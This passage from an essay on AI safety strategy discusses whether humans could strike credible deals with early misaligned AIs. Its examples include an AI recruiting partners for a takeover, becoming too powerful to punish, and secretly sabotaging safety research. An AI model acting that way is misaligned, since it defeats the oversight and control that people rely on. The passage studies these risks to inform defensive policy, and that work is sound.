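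Better institutions may still make some larger promises believable. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a society that prepares for advanced AI with new AI tools for arbitration and deal-making and institutions committed to honoring agreements. These could help when no party is dominant and others can punish a cheater, but they would do less for someone deciding whether to help an AI become too powerful to punish.

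### Human promises to an AI

Humans can try to win the AI's cooperation as well as the loyalty of its possible recruits. If an early AI expects a fair deal from humans, it has less reason to seek partners for a takeover. But it would have its own doubts about whether humans would keep their word.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of an AI's situation, which makes it hard for the AI to tell whether an offer is real. Developers also routinely lie to AI systems in tests, according to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*. The draft builds on a proposal by Lukas Finnveden that companies state when they intend to tell their AIs the truth. Such a policy works only if the AI believes the company has adopted it.

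Even an AI that believed the offer might worry that it couldn't keep what it received. It can't legally own property, and humans could take back money held in its name. One AI company also can't promise a share of the future on behalf of its government or humanity. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. For example, humans could give an AI something it can use immediately in return for evidence that it had secretly sabotaged safety research.

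Such a deal would require much less trust than a promise to share power after a victory. The evidence could also reach people the AI might otherwise recruit, and they would learn more about its aims and abilities while others could still help them stop it.
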